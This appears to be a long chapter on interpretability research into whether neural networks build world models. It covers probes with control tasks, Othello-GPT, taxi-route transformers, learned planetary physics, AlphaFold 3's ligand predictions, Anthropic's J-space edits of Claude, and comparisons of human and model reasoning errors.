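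Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. These tags follow no rule of grammar, and a probe can only memorise them word by word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, still presents the resulting measure:

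$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task. But the one with 1,000 units learns arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo.

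*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can solve a control task. Its method prompts the language model to produce the labels itself. This method scored 74% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real tags, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison. The study's other tests suggested the opposite. A layer that makes words easy to identify also helps with random tags, so a high control score may come from the layer and not the probe.

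A good control should be able to use the same shortcut as the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when researchers transplanted them. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

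Control tasks can't show that a network uses what a probe finds. For that, researchers have to intervene, and Millière and Buckner describe three ways to do it:

- Ablation switches off some units. If the network gets worse, the units mattered, but damage to many other places might have had the same effect.
- Nullspace projection removes one property. Researchers train a linear probe for the property, delete the part of the activity that the probe relies on, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until linear probes no longer find anything.
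- Activation patching copies activity from one run into another. Researchers record a model's activity on "The capital of France is" and insert part of it while the model processes the same sentence about Germany. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that part carries information the model uses.

An intervention is most convincing when it produces a specific error that the researchers predicted. In one experiment, researchers altered BERT's activity to represent a word as either inside or outside a relative clause. One change made BERT's mistakes in matching verbs to their subjects more common and the other made them less common, as expected from the grammar.

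### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known test of these methods uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so it's hard to work out each disc's current colour from a list of moves.

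Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists. It received no rules and no picture of the board. Each square was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that B4 is next to C4. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice was illegal in only 0.01% of positions in new games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The network had not simply memorised the games, because the error rate was still just 0.02% when it was trained without any games that opened with C5, one of only four possible openings.

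The Othello network might still have relied on rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which. To test whether it represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network. The untrained network served as a control, and the higher error there suggests that the probe relied on something the trained network had learned.

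Li and colleagues then edited the activity until the probe read a slightly different board *B*′, with one disc changed to the other colour. They used gradient descent on the activity instead of the weights:

$$h\leftarrow h-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L(\mathrm{probe}(h),B')}{\partial h}.$$

*L* is the difference between the board the probe reads and the one the researchers want, and α sets the size of each step. The researchers had to repeat the edit in every later layer because those layers can also use activity from earlier moves, which still represents the old board.

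If the network uses the board, its moves should now be legal on the altered board. If eight moves were legal there, for example, the researchers took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Across 1,000 positions, the unedited network made an average of 2.68 such errors and the edited one 0.12. For another 1,000 boards that can't occur in any legal game, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The training games can't have contained those boards, so the network couldn't have picked the right moves by recalling similar positions.

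The activity meets all three criteria. It carries information about the board, the network uses it to choose moves, and after an edit it misrepresents the real game and leads the network to choose moves that would suit the false board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The evidence still had a weakness, because only the more powerful probe had worked, and it might have done part of the computation itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect whether a disc is black or white, while Othello-GPT records whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

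| Probe, at its best layer | Squares read correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear, on an untrained network | 37.0% |
| Linear, for black, white and empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer, for black, white and empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, for mine, yours and empty | 99.6% |

The arithmetic explains why the colours were so hard to read. Write +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

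$$\text{colour}=\text{owner}\times\text{turn}.$$

This is another case of the XOR function, which no weighted sum of the owner and the turn can compute. A linear probe for colour can identify the empty squares but does no better than chance on the rest. About half the squares are empty in an average position, so the probe should score around 75%, as it did.

The edits also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activity at every layer, instead of running many steps of gradient descent. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates the board and then picks the legal moves. Researchers can read the board linearly even from a single-layer transformer, though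 less clearly than from deeper ones.

The two steps don't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal board changed its moves in these positions, with 0.11 errors on average. The network probably has several ways to reach an answer, so it can have a real model of the board and also use rules of thumb.

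Researchers disagree about how much the Othello work shows about understanding. The computer scientist Andrew Ng took it as evidence that "LLMs build world models" and, with qualifications, that they understand the world to some extent. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT learned a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. But a system can use a map well and still lack some of the abilities needed to make a new one, even if its representation is called a world model.

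### Similar states in different networks

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that different networks come to share this kind of structure. According to their "Platonic representation hypothesis", networks trained on varied data converge on the same internal geometry because all the data reflect the same world. Two networks have the same geometry if inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other, even when the numbers representing each input look unrelated.

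If the hypothesis is true, networks are less likely to be learning arbitrary cues, since there is no obvious reason why different networks would converge on the same ones. But convergence alone doesn't prove that they have learned real structure. Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, so networks can also share weaknesses.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) looked for similar internal states in seven language models they trained on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, each model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate was 3–6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. After the researchers aligned the internal states of different models, the similarities ranged from 69% to 97%.

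"Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis" concludes that all seven models it tested learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", or identifying the right squares without labelled examples. But the scores it gives for individual models measure legal moves and similarity, not grounding. It also compares models trained on only 20,000 games, and 15–38% of those models' moves were still illegal. Models can apparently have similar internal states well before they master the rules, so the similarity is weak evidence that they represent the board correctly.

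A similarity score also needs a baseline. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on pairs of related games. One pair had identical rules, but the second game used scrambled symbols for the squares. The directions that probes found for the two boards seemed unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, but the best rotation raised this to 0.98. Random directions reached 0.68 in the same procedure, because a rotation in 512 dimensions can make almost any two sets of directions look fairly alike.

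Chawla and colleagues also checked whether the network could use the rotated states. They gave it moves from the ordinary game, rotated its activity partway through, and found that it predicted the matching moves of the scrambled game almost perfectly. Without the rotation, it did worse than random guessing. For games with different rules, directions from one game's probe could edit the network's representation of the other game's board nearly as well as directions from that game's own probe.

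These results are good evidence that a network can reuse one structure for inputs that look quite different. They are less relevant to the hypothesis itself, which is about separate networks, because both games were in the same network, which could save space by sharing structure between them. Results from small models of a board game also can't show whether large models of images and text converge.

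### Places and dates in Llama 2

Text describes a far bigger world than Othello. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes can extract the locations of places and the dates of events from the internal activity of Meta's Llama 2. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites this as part of the evidence that language models contain representations "far richer than their token-level objective requires".

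An earlier study shows how to check that such a probe has found something. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the geographical labels at random, trained the same probe again, and calculated the reduction in error:

$$1-\frac{\text{error with real labels}}{\text{error with shuffled labels}}.$$

For example, if a probe misses cities by 1,000 kilometres on average, and by 4,000 when their coordinates are shuffled, the reduction in error is 0.75. A value near zero would mean that the activity contained no geographic information that the probe could read.

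Even a value close to 1 would not settle the second criterion. Writers often mention neighbouring towns together, so a model that tracks which names occur together will end up with states arranged partly by distance. A probe could read a map from this arrangement even if the model never used the map. Llama 2 may still use the coordinates. To find out, researchers would have to shift a city's position in the model's activity and see whether the model's answers about time zones, distances and neighbouring towns changed to match.

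### How language models add

Researchers can compare a model's method for arithmetic with known procedures. The small network for modular addition learned only that task, so researchers could work out its whole method. A language model adds with the same layers it uses for everything else, and studies have described its method in different ways.

In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded that several open models add with a "bag of heuristics". Many units each respond to one simple pattern, such as an answer in a certain range or with a certain last digit, and raise the scores of all answers that fit it. No unit can compute the sum alone, but the right answer gets support from the most units.

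In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark described a trigonometric method for addition in models of similar size. The models represent each number by its position on several circles, as in modular addition, and on a straight line according to its size. They combine the positions of two numbers to get the position of their sum. On a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, each step is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where numbers that end in 5 are. On a circle that repeats every 100 numbers, the angles for 36 and 59 add up to 342°, the position of 95.

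In 2025, Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models computed 36 + 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the answer, and the other uses the 6 and 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1, so a model's account of its own method is poor evidence of what it did.

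These descriptions overlap. The circle that repeats every 10 numbers encodes the last digit, as Anthropic's second path does. A unit that responds to answers ending in 5 looks like a heuristic when we study it alone, but it could also be one of many units that read the same circle.

Whether this is an algorithm or pattern matching depends on whether an algorithm must work for numbers of any length. If it only has to be a fixed series of operations that gives right answers to new sums, the model has one. The method is clearly more than a list of answers, since a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, while a table of last digits has only 100. Schoolchildren also memorise a small table of single-digit sums before they add longer numbers, but the school method repeats the same step for each column, so it works for numbers of any length. The two paths for 36 + 59 contain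 no such repeated step, and we can't infer from them that the model could add 20-digit numbers. These studies haven't found an algorithm in the model that covers every length.

### States that Claude can put into words

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance which property to look for. In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that starts from the model's vocabulary instead, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word, it finds the direction of internal activity that makes Claude more likely to produce that word now or later. The researchers calculated how a small change in the activity *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* affects the final layer at the same and later positions *t*′, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

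$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Multiplying an internal state by this matrix, and then by the one Claude uses to score words, gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to lead Claude to produce. The averaging removes effects specific to one text. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of states that can be formed by combining a small number of word directions, usually 25 at most.

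Anthropic's shorter account, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers edited these states. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8 without mentioning a spider, but "spider" appears in the J-space partway through its processing. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude answered 6. The edit would not have changed the answer if Claude had relied on a stored link between the question and the number 8, so Claude must have first identified the animal and then used that result to find the number of legs.

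Another edit replaced "France" with "China" while Claude answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If Claude had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit could have changed only one answer. The probes of Llama 2 could not provide this kind of evidence, though the edit concerns which country a text is about, not where the country lies.

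In a control experiment in the longer paper, the researchers split the activity associated with a concept into the part in the J-space, typically 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. They asked Claude to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced the J-space part with another item's, the new item appeared among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they replaced the rest instead, at the same strength, it appeared in only 5%. So over nine-tenths of the activity associated with a concept had little effect on Claude's report.

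The method covers only concepts that are single tokens, and its word lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The evidence is also not independent, because Anthropic was studying its own model. Anthropic invited outside comment, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report changed partly in response to their questions. The "workspace" is a comparison with a theory of the human brain, in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and reasoning. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

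When the researchers removed the most active contents of the J-space throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. In another test, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when Claude only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

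This supports Harding's decision to define use relative to a task. Claude uses the edited state to name the language but not to write in it, so it must represent the language in more than one place, and the edit makes those representations inconsistent.

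## Tests for a single consistent model of a domain

The parts of a network can be inconsistent with one another, as when an edit made Claude misname the language of a passage it could still continue. A network's accurate predictions might come from one consistent model of its domain, or from many local rules that give the same answers on familiar examples and conflicting answers elsewhere. To find out which, researchers have tested networks in domains where the true model is known exactly, such as a street map, a board game and the law of gravity.

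### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to continue lists of directions through Manhattan. Each list gave a start, a destination and a series of turns, such as north, north-east and east. The training data did not include the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one network on the shortest routes for real taxi journeys and another on random walks.

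Both networks almost always chose a legal next turn, and the first found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But legal turns are weak evidence of a map. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and play until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make legal moves in over 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

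Vafa and colleagues therefore looked further ahead, with two tests:

- **Compression.** Two different routes lead to the same intersection, with the same destination. The same continuations are now legal, so the network should accept the same ones after both routes.
- **Distinction.** Two routes lead to different places. The network should accept continuations that are legal from one place and reject them from the other.

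A network accepts a continuation if it assigns every turn in it a probability above 1%. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
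| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes mostly failed to handle detours that a driver with a map could have managed, even when only one turn in ten was chosen for it.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, using real streets wherever they could. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and many could exist only as flyovers. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate was much closer to the real one. The researchers concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map".

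The same tests gave a clearer result for Othello. A network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, and one trained on championship games scored 0.00. With 10% of moves replaced at random, 97% of the first network's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the second's. Good players avoid most legal positions, so a network can predict their moves using patterns that hold only in the positions those players reach. In both domains, the networks trained on random moves learned more of the structure.

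*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* tests game-trained networks more strictly, by searching for legal move sequences that lead a network to make an illegal move. The 2026 study found such sequences for every training method tested. Networks trained on many high-quality games had previously looked sound.

### A second look inside the taxi network

A network can make an illegal turn because its map is wrong, or because it has the right map but tracks its position on the map incorrectly. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-walk network to find out which error had occurred.

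They found a direction in the network's activity for nearly every intersection and could use these directions to read the taxi's position. When they edited that position to place the taxi next to its destination, the network made the right final turn at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. To check the streets, they activated one intersection, gave the network a turn and recorded which intersection became more active. The correct neighbour ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%. The network therefore uses a mostly accurate map.

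The errors came mostly from superposition. The network represents over 4,500 intersections largely within 244 dimensions, so their directions overlap. On long journeys, the signal for the current intersection can become weaker than the signal for a wrong one, and the network then outputs a turn that is legal at a different intersection. Training journeys typically started nine moves from the destination, but the journeys used to draw the impossible map had a median distance of 32. Removing the interference reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63–90%, depending on the type of failure.

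The low compression score has a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the network had the right intersection at the end of both routes. It made its errors later, on difficult continuations. The test samples 30 continuations, and a pair fails if the network rejects even one turn in any of them. If each continuation has 20 turns, a network that wrongly rejects one turn in a thousand will pass only 55% of the time.

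The impossible map therefore showed the network's mistakes, not its internal map. Vafa and colleagues' control had used random errors, which don't resemble the errors a network makes when it loses track of its position. But the reanalysis doesn't explain away the much worse failures of the network trained on shortest routes. The practical problem also remains, because a network with the right map can still give bad directions if it loses track of where the car is.

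Training methods can change how consistent such networks are. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 for a taxi network that also learned to predict its own next internal state. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), predicting several turns at once made the network better at treating different routes alike (compression) but slightly worse at telling places apart.

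### The inductive bias probe

A scientist with a good model of a domain can use it for new problems after seeing only a few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test, the inductive bias probe, which measures which functions a trained network tends to learn from little new data.

For Othello, the state is the position on the board. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all games leading to the same board had the same label. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples, meaning that they trained it a little further, and recorded its answers for other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and calculated

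$$R=\Pr[\text{same answer}\mid\text{same state}],$$
$$D=\Pr[\text{different answers}\mid\text{different states}].$$

Neither measure is enough alone. A model that always answers 1 gets a perfect *R* of 1, because it gives the same answer to any two games with the same board. But it can't tell different boards apart, so its *D* is 0. A model that labels every game at random has a *D* of 0.5, which matches the true model's, since two different boards get different random labels only half the time. But its *R* is also 0.5, while the true model's is 1. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect.

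The Othello transformer chose legal moves 99.9% of the time. On the probe, it scored 0.70 for *R* and 0.62 for *D*. The same architecture scored 0.71 and 0.84 without any Othello training, so learning the game had not increased the network's tendency to rely on the board state.

The network was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same legal moves. *D* was 0.46 for those pairs and 0.63 for other pairs. This makes sense for a network trained only to predict moves. Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar directions, even though the network could tell them apart.

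These scores are hard to reconcile with the experiments in which editing Othello-GPT's internal board changed its moves. The random labels may partly explain the conflict. A network that represents 64 separate squares will tend to treat two boards alike if they differ by one disc, but the probe gives those boards unrelated labels. That could lower *D* even in a network that represents the board very well. The random labels don't explain the low *R*, because fine-tuned copies that relied only on the board would have given the same answer for every game that reached the same board.

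Othello training did help with more natural questions. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% without the earlier training. So the network had learned something useful about boards, but it also used other properties of the game record when learning a new task.

### Accurate orbits and five wrong laws of gravity

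Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment used planets. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999. (*R*² measures how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect.) Kepler could predict orbits too. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had also got as far as Newton, whose law gives the force between a star of mass $m_2$ and a planet of mass $m_1$ at distance *r*:

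$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

They fine-tuned the network to predict this force, then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that matches a set of numbers, to find the law that its answers implied. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19$m_1$)), which doesn't contain the distance or the star's mass. As a check, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the answers of the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its answers then gave Newton's law for all five samples.

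The researchers also ran a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model got a planet's positions and ten values of the force, with no hint that the values were forces, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most results were poor. All three models could surely have recited Newton's law, so the difficulty was recognising that it applied.

### Two replies about the planets

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate symbol. At the start of training, bin 3,000 was no more closely related to bin 3,001 than to bin 12. The network had to learn from examples which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. In its internal codes for the bins,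 a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds, so the codes represented distance too imprecisely for calculating 1/*r*².

Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates as plain numbers. Small errors built up from one prediction to the next until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the past positions during training fixed this, because the network learned to correct for slightly wrong inputs.

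A network with a memory of 100 positions learned Kepler's solution. Linear probes could read the size and shape of the ellipse from the network's activity with an *R*² of 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When the researchers cut the memory to two positions, the probes read the force better than the ellipse, with an *R*² of 0.999 for the force.

Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's laws. For a short time step Δ*t*,

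$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+\mathbf a_t\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term is the bend due to gravity, where **a** is the acceleration, or force per unit of mass. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to compute the bend to predict well.

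This shows that an ordinary transformer can arrive at Newtonian forces, which undermines any claim that a network fitted to data cannot do so. I don't think it shows that networks find such laws without help, because the researchers knew which law they wanted and chose the network's memory to suit it. The Keplerian network, which had the longer memory, made better predictions, so anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would have kept it. The researchers also had to know about forces to look for them with a probe, as they acknowledge.

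Liu and colleagues' task was also easier because every star in their simulations had the same mass, which meant the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In the 2025 experiment, the stars' masses varied tenfold, and two positions of a planet aren't enough to determine its star's mass.

Kepler's ellipse holds only while one star's gravity dominates. If a second star passed by, the force law would still apply, but the planet would no longer follow the ellipse.

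The other reply, from Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, is that fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it is meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and read the force with a linear probe. On new kinds of solar system, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe of the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05, and the network had lost some of its information about speed and distance.

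Internò and colleagues think this happened because the fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, so the network could fit them without the general law. This is a good objection to the part of the 2025 study that used our own solar system. It is less convincing for the five wrong formulas, because those came after fine-tuning on about 9,000 systems with varied stars. The unchanged network's law was also only approximate. Its formula contained 1/*r*² plus a leftover term, and the probe's average error was about 25%.

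Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction, by making it look as if the original network had already learned the physics. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues' networks predicted badly, and the linear probe found almost no information about energy. Full fine-tuning still cut the error from 140% to 18%.

### Drug molecules in ruined binding sites

Protein models provide a test outside toy domains. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, and "co-folding" models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the position of the small molecule, or ligand, together. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 0.2 nanometres of its true position in 80.5% of cases on a standard benchmark. It also notes continuing concern that the models' training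 data overlap with such tests.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models by disrupting the pocket where a protein binds another molecule. They started with the protein CDK2, which holds the negatively charged molecule ATP partly with positively charged amino acids. They replaced the 11 amino acids that touch ATP and ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

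| Change to the pocket | ATP bound in simulation | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in the pocket |
| All 11 replaced by glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | ATP in much the same position |
| All 11 replaced by phenylalanine, which is bulky | 0% | Two models left ATP fully inside, and two moved it partly |
| Each replaced by a very different amino acid | 0% | ATP still in the pocket |

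The last two rows are the strongest evidence against a consistent model. Some of the predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The glycine result looks just as striking but is much weaker evidence, because the simulation suggests that ATP would often stay in the emptied pocket.

Masters and colleagues then made the same kinds of change to 285 protein–ligand pairs and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among its more confident predictions, 78% were correct for the unmodified proteins. After the changes, 42% to 52% still had the ligand in its original position.

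The models did respond to some changes. When the researchers replaced ATP's negative groups with more and more positive ones, AlphaFold 3 and one other model eventually moved part of the molecule out of the pocket. Another model, Chai-1, expelled a sugar after the researchers added a single methyl group to it. The researchers took this as the expected response, but in their own simulation the altered sugar stayed bound 81% of the time. Moving a ligand is no better evidence that a model has learned physics than leaving it in place, unless the model moves it at the point where binding would actually fail.

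Masters and colleagues suggest a plausible cause. The models look up related proteins in a database, and a protein with 11 changes still has the same relatives. In nature, close relatives usually bind similar molecules, so a model can do well on a benchmark of natural proteins without calculating forces between atoms. This is a shortcut, like the cow classifier's reliance on grass, although the partial responses suggest that the models have learned more than this.

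### Two networks that draw the same skull

All these tests look for inputs on which a collection of local rules would produce different outputs from a single consistent model, but such inputs may not exist. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same output for every possible input but work quite differently inside.

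Each network draws one picture, a skull. Its input is a pixel's position and its output is that pixel's colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and the software randomly changed the networks that drew them. The researchers trained the second by gradient descent to copy the finished skull.

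Because the input is a position, one can also draw each hidden unit's output as an image. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears early and later units build on it. For instance, a unit that computes *x*² has the same value at *x* = 3 and *x* = −3, so anything that depends only on that unit and the height is the same on both sides. The copy has no such shared part. Its hidden units show irregular patches, and the two halves of the skull match only at the final layer.

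Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make one eye wink, and the result is still a skull. In the copy, changing a weight distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured, because it handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because pieces that should be independent affect one another. They call the ideal alternative unified and factored.

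They suspect that large models have the same problem. GPT-3 could add three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but in all three trials it gave the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten. It seems to have had more than one way of adding. GPT-4 gets both right, but its answers alone can't show whether it has one general method or just more partial methods with fewer gaps.

Othello-GPT shows that a network can have one consistent representation of the current state and still compute it with many narrow rules. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found such rules in the network, including one that updates three squares if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied. Together, these rules produce a representation of the board that researchers can read and edit.

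Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the skull example is weak evidence about large models. The bred network's order comes partly from the people who chose the pictures, since they settled on a symmetrical shape long before anyone saw a skull in it. The copy was trained to fit only one picture and was never rewarded for being easy to modify. For a network trained to draw thousands of different skulls, learning symmetry once might be more efficient than learning it separately for each skull, much as Zhang and colleagues' theorem favours shared variables when there are many tasks. Kumar and colleagues propose that experiment but haven't run it.

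## Comparisons with human errors

GPT-3 could add up pencils but not chickens, which suggests that it had no general understanding of addition. This inference assumes that anyone who understands addition would get both sums right, which is surely true here. But critics often treat errors as evidence against neural networks without checking whether people make them too. Mirzadeh and colleagues, for example, didn't test people on the kiwi problem. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner calls the habit of judging machines against an exaggerated view of human competence "anthropofabulation".

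Adults who can state the rule for even numbers are slow to judge that 798 is even, and often call it odd. Many who get it right still say that 798 is "less even" than 400. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) cite this example and test whether people and language models make the same mistakes about everyday causes and effects.

### Paintings, stoves and stew

Their test has 433 short problems, each with two possible answers. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to choose whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. The correct answer is north. In another, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In some problems the reader chooses the outcome, and in others the reader is given the outcome and chooses what led to it.

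The researchers gave these problems to 142 people and 46 language models. People got 71% right, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-5.2 87%. The most accurate open model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, did about as well as people. A smaller Gemma model with 12 billion parameters got 61% right, but its pattern of answers was the closest to the human pattern.

| Kind of problem | People | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | +15.7 |
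| An action leaves an object's state as it was | 79% | +2.7 |
| An action changes an object's position | 88% | +12.0 |
| An action leaves an object's position as it was | 70% | −1.0 |
| In front of or behind something distant, such as a city | 75% | +4.5 |
| In front of or behind something near, such as a painting | 67% | +1.3 |
| North or south of something distant | 64% | −2.5 |
| North or south of something near | 58% | −7.3 |

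The figures for Gemma measure how strongly it preferred the right answer, and a negative number means it preferred the wrong one. In each pair of rows, the second kind was harder for both people and Gemma. Across all 22 combinations of problem type and question format, the correlation between the human and Gemma results was 0.89.

Wording sometimes had extreme effects. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people answered that the coffee would get colder. When stew was on the table instead, fewer than 1% said it would get colder. I doubt that many of them believe a stove can heat a pot on the table. They probably assumed that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew, a sensible guess about what the writer meant. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their problems are somewhat ambiguous. Errors on the compass problems are harder to excuse, because turning around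 never changes what is north of you.

Careless guessing can't explain the stew answers, since guessing would give about 50%. To test for carelessness more generally, the researchers recruited a second group and repeated questions that people had got wrong. People tended to make the same mistakes again, and wrote justifications for them. The researchers estimated that a wrong first answer made a wrong second answer 3.8 times as likely. This figure is hard to interpret, because the paper describes repeating only the missed questions, which would leave no correct first answers for comparison. The paper also gives the size of the second group as 70 in one place and 49 in another.

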